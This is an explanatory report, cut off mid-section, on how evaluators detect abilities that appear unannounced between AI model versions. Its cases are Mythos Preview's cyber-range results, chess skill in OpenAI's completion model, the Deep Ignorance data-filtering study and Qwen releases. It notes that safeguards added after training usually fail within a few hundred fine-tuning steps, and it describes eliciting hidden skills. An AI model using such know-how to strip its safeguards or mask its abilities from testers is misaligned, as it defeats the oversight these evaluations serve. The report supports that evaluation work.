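# Detecting capabilities that appear unannounced between versions of an AI model

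## What counts as a capability that appears unannounced?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months. A new version can sometimes do things its predecessor could not, even though it is no larger and the developer neither designed nor announced the change. One possible cause is that developers update the training text between versions, and the model can learn new abilities from the updated text. Evaluators, who test models for useful and dangerous skills, try to notice such abilities early and find out where they came from.

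Two tests from spring 2026 illustrate how much a model can change while keeping its name. In April the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported on Claude Mythos Preview, then the most capable model of the American company Anthropic. AISI ran it on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model starts inside and must carry an attack through to a set goal. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It never finished "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial plant. A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts),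 which was also called Mythos Preview. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, two checkpoints that were equally good at "The Last Ones" would produce a split at least as lopsided as 3 and 6 more than a third of the time. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives better evidence because it combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early checkpoint is very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The later checkpoint is about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the people who had found Mythos Preview no better than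 GPT-5.5 were talking about the early checkpoint.

There was a jump between versions, and nothing in the tests suggests that new data caused it. The checkpoint that AISI tested first was an unfinished internal one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model on 7 April, describes outside cyber tests with the same pattern of results, in which the model solved a corporate range but not an industrial one, and identifies the model tested as "an early snapshot". Epoch AI identifies the later checkpoint as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, so the partners already had the stronger model while the public was reading about the weaker one. An unfinished model should improve as its training continues, and AISI offers no further explanation of the rise. AISI does conclude that a notable jump can occur without a new release, which matters for any rule about when to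 retest.

### The stages of training

Identifying where an ability came from requires a rough understanding of how developers make a model. They start with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model is trained on a very large corpus to predict each next fragment of text from what precedes it. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights. Many developers then add mid-training, which continues this process on a smaller, carefully selected mixture of text, often rich in mathematics and code. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer teaches it to behave like one by showing it examples of good answers, or by setting it tasks and rewarding success, which is called reinforcement learning.

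A new version of a model can gain an ability in four broad ways. The developer may use more compute, by training a larger network or training for longer. It may change the network's architecture or the training algorithm. It may change the post-training, for instance by rewarding success at a kind of task that earlier versions were never trained on. Or it may change the corpus for pretraining or mid-training by using newer web pages, new sources or new filters, which is called a data refresh. For example, a developer that adds a large collection of chess games to the corpus may end up with a model that plays chess.

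A data refresh and new post-training overlap, because the tasks and sample answers used in post-training are also data, and developers now put machine-written text into the pretraining corpus. They differ here in whether the developer is aiming for a particular skill. Developers who build a set of rewarded tasks usually know what skill the tasks are for, but they may replace last year's web crawl with this year's without any particular skill in mind, and nobody can read the whole crawl.

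Outsiders rarely learn enough to tell these routes apart. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos Preview as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It adds that "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" followed. That is a fair outline of the process, but it includes no proportions, so a reader could not tell from it whether, for example, the share of security writing had doubled since the previous model.

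### Capability, disposition and elicitation

A capability is something a model can do when a tester prompts and equips it properly, such as finishing "The Last Ones." A disposition is how a model tends to behave. The two can move in opposite directions. Mythos Preview is much better at cyberattacks than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, yet in Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often.

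A change in a model's willingness to do a task can look like a new skill. Suppose one version declines to write a certain kind of program and the next version writes it. A tester who counts finished programs will record a gain in ability, even though only the willingness has changed.

Elicitation means bringing out a capability through the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number of tries, and sometimes a little extra training. It can change a score a lot without any change to the model. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known flaws in real software. With a spending limit of $2 per flaw, the model reproduced 28.9% of them. With thirty tries and no such limit, the same weights reached 66.7%, at about $45 a task.

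AISI knowingly accepts this kind of distortion to keep results comparable over time. It allows every model 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task in the suite of short cyber tasks it uses for its trend lines, and it warns that this cap understates what recent models can do. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under the cap, but solved it on every attempt once the cap was removed.

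### A working definition

With these terms in hand, a capability of a new version counts as unannounced, relative to an earlier version, when four conditions hold:

1. The earlier version lacks the ability under a given elicitation.
2. The new version has it under the same elicitation.
3. The developer's account of the new version does not mention it.
4. The difference in scale between the versions did not predict it.

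An ability that meets all four is a surprise, whatever produced it. The subject of this report turns on a fifth condition:

5. The cause is the data. Had the developer trained the new version in the same way on the old corpus, the ability would be missing.

All of these are harder to check than they look, beginning with the claim that an earlier version lacks an ability. "The Last Ones" does not qualify, because the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview already solved it sometimes, so AISI saw only an improvement. "Cooling Tower" is a better candidate, but a run of failures does not prove inability. A model that succeeds one time in four will still fail ten times in a row about once in eighteen. AISI also points out that the early checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The checkpoint's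 results on the ranges were also still improving at 100 million tokens, the most that AISI allowed, and a tester can only show that an ability is absent within a given token limit.

Giving both versions the same elicitation is the obvious precaution, but it can still miss a new capability. AISI found that recent models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so two versions may perform similarly on a small budget and very differently on a large one. A tester with little money would not see the difference.

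Anthropic was open about Mythos Preview's cyber skill, which was the main reason it gave for not releasing the model to the public. But readers could easily miss the difference between the checkpoints. Anthropic's 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software, cites the model's success on both ranges in AISI's tests. It uses the single name Mythos Preview and does not mention an earlier, weaker result.

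The condition on scale distinguishes these capabilities from the better-known "emergent abilities", which Anthropic defines as skills that smaller models did not show and that training did not necessarily aim at. Emergent abilities come with increases in scale. If a model ten times the size of its predecessor can suddenly do long multiplication, the increase in size is the likely cause, and a good forecast might have predicted the ability. An ability that appears without an increase in size or compute needs another explanation.

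### Where did Mythos Preview's cyber skill come from?

The last condition, the cause, is the hardest to establish. For example, hardly anyone disputes that Mythos Preview's cyber skill rose, but informed people still disagree about why.

Anthropic's launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), calls the model's cyber capabilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills" ("agentic" meaning that the model works through long tasks on its own). The reasoning is that a model skilled enough to change complex software can also find where it breaks. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* makes a stronger claim, that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills and they followed from general improvement. The second claim does not follow from the first, since the model's cyber skills could rest on its coding skills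 and still have received a good deal of specific training.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who works on post-training, suspects that Mythos Preview was trained specifically on cybersecurity tasks, though he has no inside information and calls his view highly speculative. He thinks the model is probably much larger than its predecessors, but that larger pretraining runs bring broad and modest gains. Mythos Preview's gains were enormous in cybersecurity, substantial in software engineering, and smaller in most other fields. In his experience, such uneven gains come from building tasks for a particular skill and rewarding success. Cybersecurity suits this method because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic also already had suitable test environments from its own safety audits.

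The small gains outside cybersecurity may partly reflect the limits of the tests, which weakens the argument from uneven gains. When models already score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores cannot rise much further, and Anthropic reports that most of the benchmarks it tracks are now too easy for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's earlier conduct gives some support to both sides. In an October 2025 post, it described Claude's cyber abilities up to then as "byproducts" of building generally useful assistants, the same account it gave of Mythos Preview six months later. But the post also said that, for Sonnet 4.5, a small team had set out to improve the finding and patching of flaws, while deliberately avoiding work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Mythos Preview's clearest advance is in that excluded area. Epoch AI finds a large gain in turning known flaws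 into working attacks. It is much less sure of a gain in finding flaws, because Project Glasswing brought a surge of spending on the search and earlier models were already good at it. The public record does not show whether Anthropic kept to its October policy. If it did, the skill that improved most was one it had not trained, and the by-product account looks strong. If it dropped the policy, Millidge may well be right.

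While training Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that followed in April 2026, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities. Whether or not the experiments worked, the company evidently thought it could change cyber skill separately from other skills. That is in slight tension with the idea that cyber skill simply comes along with good coding, though it doesn't explain how the skill rose in the first place.

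A simpler explanation is size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, so it should be above their trend. Anthropic measured that trend with its own index, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It found that progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the two periods. The company says it cannot tell from this measurement why progress sped up. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributes the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, but it withholds the details as "research-sensitive". Outside reviewers received more information, but the public cannot tell whether those advances concerned design, post-training or data.

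These explanations are compatible. A larger model with better pretraining could have learned most of the skill from code and then had some targeted practice, and a data refresh could also have contributed. To separate the causes, someone would have to retrain the model with one ingredient left out and see whether the skill disappeared. Only Anthropic could do that for a model of this size, and it would be enormously expensive. Other researchers have to work with smaller models, or with the few whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

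## Can new training data alone give a model a new ability?

This question is easier to study in chess than in cybersecurity. The rules never change, free software can grade the play, and players already record their games as text. They use Portable Game Notation (PGN), a list of moves that might begin "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". A language model that continues such a list is in effect playing chess, whether or not its developer meant it to.

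### The chess surprise of September 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues the text it receives instead of holding a conversation. On 18 September Grant Slatton (2023) wrote on Twitter that it played chess at around 1800 Elo. Elo is the standard chess rating scale, and 1800 is the level of a good club player.

Slatton had recently tried to build a chess program on GPT-4, a chat model, giving it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room for step-by-step reasoning. It lost badly to an engine that looks one move ahead. He gave the new model only a header imitating a grandmaster game and the moves so far. It beat Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, when Stockfish was weakened to a rating of about 1700, and lost respectably at 2000. Slatton also shared results from another user, who had the new model play 150 games against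 Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4 and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. Nicholas Carlini (2023) connected the model to the chess site Lichess and reported in *Playing chess with large language models* that he saw no illegal move in at least a few thousand.

The most careful test came from Mathieu Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, who collected 878 games by four OpenAI models. The opponents were Stockfish at several strengths and a program that moves at random. These are the results against Stockfish, with an illegal move counted as a loss:

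| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| gpt-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | too few legal games |
| text-davinci-003 | completion, older | 52 | 98% | too few legal games |

Acher's own estimate for the instruct model is 1750, give or take 50, because almost a quarter of its games used a setting that makes the output more random and weakens the play. The 16% also makes the model look worse than it was. In 49 of the 70 spoiled games, it wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White. It was nearly always playing Black in those games, usually in a lost position, so this could be called resigning. It tried to move a piece in a way the rules forbid in fewer than 2% of games, whereas nearly all of GPT-4's illegal moves were of that kind.

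Acher concluded that training a model for chat makes it worse at chess. That fits three rows of the table but not the last, text-davinci-003, which broke the rules in every game but one. It is an older completion model, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model too, so something other than chat training must explain the difference between them.

A likely answer is in an appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), which used chess puzzles as one test of whether weak models can supervise strong ones. OpenAI disclosed there that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI has never published the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Adam Karvonen (2024) guesses in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that it included a similar collection. This is a good guess because OpenAI made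 both models, but nobody outside the company can confirm it or trace the skill to particular documents without the data.

The case can be shown to meet only some of the five conditions for an unannounced ability that comes from data. The older completion model lacked the ability, and the newer one had it under the same style of prompt. OpenAI's description of the newer model, which Simon Willison (2024) quotes in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, said it had "similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models" and gave no hint of chess. The condition on scale cannot be checked because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, and the condition on data rests on the guess just described.

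It is less clear that the skill surprised OpenAI. Boris Power, who worked there, had already said on Twitter that the company's models played at a rating of around 1800 and that he didn't think anything had been published. Somebody at OpenAI also deliberately applied a rating cut-off when choosing the games for GPT-4, so the company may have planned the ability even though it did not announce it.

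### An ability can be present and hidden

GPT-4's pretraining data certainly contained chess games, yet in Acher's tests it played about 400 Elo points below a model that OpenAI compared to GPT-3-era models. Either chat training had destroyed the skill or the chat format prevented GPT-4 from using it.

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight set 13 models against Stockfish on its easiest setting, asking each to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move in standard notation. A LessWrong post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* (2024), reports a huge gap between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and all the others. According to a reader quoted in Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models*, Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves and gave OpenAI's models ten tries before substituting a random legal move. The open models therefore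 lost by choosing bad legal moves.

Dynomight offered four explanations:

1. Large base models can play chess, and instruction tuning destroys the ability.
2. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
3. Some versions of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, suit chess better than others.
4. Different types of data compete, and a model learns chess only if chess makes up enough of its corpus.

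The comparison counts against the first explanation, instruction tuning. If that were the cause, other developers' base models should have played much better than their chat models, but the gap was nowhere near as large as the one between OpenAI's models. A reader on LessWrong objected that Dynomight had prompted the base models with instructions, which is not how they are normally used, so the test may have understated their ability.

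Dynomight then went back to GPT-4o, a newer chat model that had done badly, and changed only the prompt. According to Willison, the two most helpful changes were including three examples of a position with a valid reply, and making the model repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own. Repeating the moves turns the task back into continuing a game record. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so chat training had left at least most of the skill intact.

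Other work supports this. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT, then well known for making illegal moves, played at a rating of around 1000 when properly prompted. The post *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes experiments in which gpt-3.5-turbo, after extra training on chess, played much better when the game so far appeared in a single block than when the same moves alternated between user and assistant messages. Even after training a model on a task, a tester may not see all it can do.

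The public discovered the skill in September 2023 because a model with the skill became available in a form that accepts bare moves. OpenAI's models may have acquired it months earlier. A tester who compares two versions through a chat window can therefore date an ability to the wrong version, or attribute it to new data when a new interface revealed it.

That leaves the second, third and fourth explanations, of which the second and fourth are about data. When Willison wrote, only OpenAI's models had shown a talent for chess, and he attributed this to the collection of PGN games. A LessWrong reader suggested that chess might make up 1 to 4% of OpenAI's documents, but gave no source.

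General-purpose models have since caught up, though not by a wide margin. In *AI Benchmark Digest*, Mikhail Doroshenko (2026) reports that in April 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led the AI Chess Leaderboard at 1810 among models that simply continue the game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led at 1869 among those that reason first. Ratings from different sets of opponents are only loosely comparable, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, between 2023 and April 2026 models improved greatly at mathematics and programming but much less at chess, as one would expect if chess skill depends mainly on chess data.

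The test set-up also still matters. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July, reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of them. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) rank more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that moves at random, and use a real engine only for some of the best. Training on chess improves play much more than general progress does. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on chess, which brought it close to much larger reasoning models. Headline ratings should be read with some care. Princeton's Queen, a language model rated 2697, contains a network taken from a chess engine. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that without that network, the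 language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

### Adding the data and taking it away

Outsiders cannot retrain OpenAI's models with the chess games left out, but Karvonen trained an ordinary small language model on chess games alone. It had 50 million weights, far fewer than any plausible estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and they started at random values. The model learned to predict the next character in five million games written as plain text. Karvonen did not give it the rules or show it a board. After one day of training on four consumer graphics cards, it played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. One model reached 1500 after a few more days of training.

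Dynomight's third explanation now looks weak, since a tiny model with a standard architecture was enough. The quality of the games mattered too. Karvonen trained one model on Stockfish's games and another on human games from Lichess, and the first played 100 to 200 points better. Stockfish was also the opponent in the tests, which may have favoured the first model.

Karvonen also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on an even mixture of web text and chess games, which is closer to training on the whole web than chess alone. It learned to play and still wrote plausible prose. But half is a very large share, so the result is little help in testing Dynomight's fourth explanation, that a model may learn chess poorly when games are rare in its training data.

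The reverse experiment removes text and checks whether an ability goes missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to see whether filtering the corpus could keep dangerous biology out of an open model. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of selected mid-training text. One model got the full corpus, while the others got a corpus without the documents that the team's filters flagged as touching on hazardous biology. The strictest filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training ones. The filtered models repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained for equally long. The models therefore differed only in their corpus, as the condition on data requires.

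The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that test harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also built a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

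| Corpus | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter, then a more selective one in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the second version, the filtered models score at or barely above chance. On the first, they keep part of their lead over chance, perhaps because some clues to the right answer survived the clean-up. The filtered models lose little general knowledge. The unfiltered model did not know much about the filtered topic to begin with, so the experiment removed a modest amount of knowledge, but it did so by changing only the training text.

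The team next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In this experiment, they failed even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models no biology.

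Evaluators can roughly tell whether an ability is hidden or absent by how easily they can elicit it. If it returns with little effort, as GPT-4o's chess did after three examples and some repetition, it was probably hidden, since an absent ability has to be learned. The test is rough because an ability that fails to return under one format may return under another, as the fine-tuning experiments with gpt-3.5-turbo showed.

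Two things limit what we can conclude from *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool may not need the missing text. The tests also measured recall of facts, which a model learns almost entirely from the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus, but not for dispositions such as toxicity, where earlier filtering experiments had mixed results. Skills may fall between the two. Deleting every document about computer security would remove many facts about known flaws, but a model that excels at programming might still work out how to find new ones. No experiment here tests that possibility, which is the one that matters for Mythos Preview.

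### Why predicting text can require a skill

In pretraining, the loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

A model trained on a new kind of text learns the easy patterns first. In chess games written in PGN, the move numbers go up by one, and a few openings account for most first moves. Memorizing games soon stops helping because there are too many possible games. When Karvonen checked 100 of the model's games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn. From there, the model can lower its loss mainly by no longer giving probability to illegal moves, and which moves are illegal depends on where the pieces are. The text never states the position, but it can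 be worked out from the moves so far. Any change to the weights that helps the model do this lowers the loss on later moves in every game, so training keeps reinforcing it. The model can then improve by predicting which legal move a player will choose. Strong players mostly choose good moves, so predicting them well requires some judgement of what a good move is.

The follow-up paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), gives direct evidence for the middle step. Karvonen trained simple classifiers to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. They were right for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights. This shows that the internal activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen edited the internal activity to delete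 a piece, left the text of the game unchanged, and counted how many of the model's moves were legal on the altered board. With the edit, 92% were legal, compared with 41% without it.

The model learns to predict moves, which isn't the same as trying to win. Carlini opened a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct replied with the same terrible move, as people do when they play it for fun. It also solved only half as many chess puzzles when Carlini reached the same positions through absurd but legal moves. Karvonen's larger model scored 70% against the weakest Stockfish from the normal starting position but 17% after 20 random moves. Random openings don't by themselves hurt the stronger side, since one Stockfish setting scored 81% against a weaker one with or without them. The model seems to have treated the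 odd moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak play. When Karvonen shifted its internal activity towards the pattern typical of skilled players, the score recovered to 43%. An unusual prompt can therefore make a test understate an ability even when the format is right.

### Why a small share is enough, and why the loss hardly shows it

Suppose a developer adds chess games to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens until they make up 0.01% of it. That is 1.5 billion tokens, or five million games at 300 tokens each, as many as Karvonen's model needed to reach a rating of 1300. Learning depends mainly on the number of examples, and a tiny share of a huge corpus can contain a great many. Training on the rest of the corpus does not necessarily erase what the model learns from them. The weights that track a chessboard have little effect on the loss for a recipe or a court judgment, so training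 on those texts tends to change them little.

The argument does not rule out Dynomight's fourth explanation, that a network has limited capacity and training may use it for things that come up more often. Karvonen's model had nothing else to learn, so its results do not test this. It is reasonable to expect rare skills to survive better in larger models, which have more capacity, but these experiments did not measure that. *Deep Ignorance* does not settle whether rare skills survive, since its strict filter removed more than 8% of the documents. It does suggest that many of those documents contributed little to the hazardous knowledge, because a more selective filter cut the share removed from mid-training by almost half and kept that knowledge almost as low.

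A model can learn chess with almost no change in the average loss the developer sees during training. Suppose the average loss over all text is 2.0, and one token in 10,000 is chess. As the model learns the game, its loss on the chess tokens falls from 3.0 to 1.0, which means the probability it gives to the right token rises from about 5% to about 37%. The average loss falls by only 0.0001 × 2.0 = 0.0002, from 2.0000 to 1.9998.

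If learning chess lowers the average loss by 0.0002, and doubling the training compute would lower it by 0.04, then learning chess has the same effect on the average as training with about a third of a percent more compute. One could measure a change that small with enough test text, but it would be useless as a warning, because many other differences between versions also move the average and the drop alone doesn't show which one caused it.

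The ability to play a full game may change far more abruptly than the loss, because a full game needs a long run of legal moves. A model that makes illegal moves 5% of the time will make at least one in about 92% of 50-move games. At 0.3%, the rate Acher measured for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, that share falls to about 14%, close to the 16% in the table. Steady improvement on single moves can therefore look like a sudden new ability when measured by completed games.

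The same drop in loss would be unmistakable after a game or two if it were measured on chess games alone, but someone would first have to think of testing chess.

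## What have successive open model releases shown?

Testers often cannot run a new test on an old closed model, because developers withdraw old versions. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can still run a model from 2023 or repeat a test whose result they doubt. These developers also tend to release the same sizes from one generation to the next, so testers can compare versions of the same size.

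Most of these developers publish the weights but not the training data, with exceptions such as the Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo. An outsider can show that a newer version does better than an older one of the same size, but has only the developer's brief description of the training data to explain why.

The main case is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 2024 and 2025 versions are far behind today's best models, but they are still useful because many researchers experimented on them and publicly disagreed about the results.

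### The same sizes with more text

Alibaba increased the pretraining corpus with each generation of Qwen. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), it grew from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 to 7 trillion for Qwen2, with much more code, mathematics and multilingual text. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, including text collected for Alibaba's specialised mathematics and coding models. Qwen3 reportedly had 36 trillion (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026).

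The newer models were better than older ones of the same size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model beats the Qwen2.5 base model of that size on all 15 benchmarks. Alibaba also found, to its surprise, that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model is competitive with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

The second result is less surprising given the compute involved. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model of the same size on twice as much text uses twice the compute. The ratios below use the sizes in the models' names and assume that each model went through its whole corpus once.

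| Newer base model | Older base model | Compute, newer ÷ older | Alibaba's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | newer model better on all 15 benchmarks |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.9 | competitive |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1 | newer model better on over half |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | newer model better on over half |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | newer model better on over half |

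When successive generations are compared at about equal training compute, the newer generation's lead usually shrinks to a modest one. The remaining lead is largest in science, mathematics and coding. Richer training data in those subjects could explain it, but so could better training methods or test questions in the training data. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence about the separate effect of new data. Matching models by size doesn't control for compute, since the developer may have doubled the compute without adding parameters.

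While preparing Qwen2, Alibaba also trained a model on a larger corpus of 12 trillion tokens. That model was not significantly better than the one trained on 7 trillion, so Alibaba used the smaller corpus, which it considered of higher quality, for its larger models. The gains between generations are therefore probably due partly to the kind of text Alibaba added, as well as the amount. Alibaba did not publish either corpus, so outsiders cannot investigate this further. It also never released the base version of Qwen3-32B, so they cannot rerun its most striking comparison.

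### Habits that matter only after more training

Two models can have similar scores and still differ in what they can learn from further training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size from Meta. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

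Qwen and Llama both started with low scores. After about 30 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. By step 250, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The Qwen base model already showed all four more often than Llama did, especially checking and backtracking. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked, though it showed more of these habits than the small one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already, because a model that never backtracks gets no reward for it.

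To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team first trained Llama briefly on worked Countdown solutions that contained them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. It did equally well when the solutions all reached wrong answers but still contained the habits. Solutions of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30 to 35%.

The next experiment is the most relevant here because it changed general training text. The team sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the habits. They then used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both groups in the same question-thought-answer format, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. They continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other before the reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen when trained on the habit-rich set but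 improved little when trained on the other.

This is good evidence that a small change in the training text can determine which abilities a model later gains. The 8.3 million tokens would be roughly one part in two million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. But Llama was trained on this text last and in a uniform format, so the text probably had much more influence than the same amount scattered through ordinary pretraining. The experiment also doesn't show where Qwen's habits came from, since it compares two model families and not two versions of Qwen.

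An evaluator who tested only the base models on Countdown would have found them similarly weak. The difference appeared after further training that anyone who downloads an open model can do, so a thorough test of an open release should include such training.

### Random rewards

A few months later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported something stranger. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, by reinforcement learning, and then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Normally the model earns a reward when its final answer is correct. Shao and colleagues replaced this with progressively worse rules. The model solved 49.4% of the problems before training, and these were its gains:

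| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned mathematics from them. The training must have brought out something already in the model. Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only from rewards that contained some information.

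Shao and colleagues proposed that the training strengthened a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short Python program and then wrote down what the program would output, though it had no way to run it. It got 61% of those answers right and 28% of the others. After training on any of the bad rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about solving the problem in Python raised its score by 15 points without any further training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

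Code accounted for only part of the gains. When the team withheld the reward from every answer containing Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500.

On one account, random rewards strengthen choices the model is already confident about because the training algorithm limits how far a token's probability may change in one round, typically to 20% of its starting value in either direction. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so without the limits, random rewards should push probabilities up and down equally. Once a probability passes a limit, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push it further out and applies only those that push it back. A token that starts at 85% can fall below its lower limit of 68% and get pushed back up, but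 it can never exceed its upper limit, which would be 102%, so its probability tends to rise.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this mechanism in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they repeated the training, performance often improved without the limits and sometimes declined with them. They also calculate that the effect of the upper limit is at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary training signal. Shao and colleagues found that results went up or down by chance in similar runs without the limits. The mechanism is still unresolved, but both teams agree that random rewards can raise the score.

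### Did Qwen remember the questions?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the explanation was contamination, meaning that the MATH-500 questions and answers were in Qwen's training data. Outsiders cannot search that data, so the team tested whether Qwen had memorized the benchmark.

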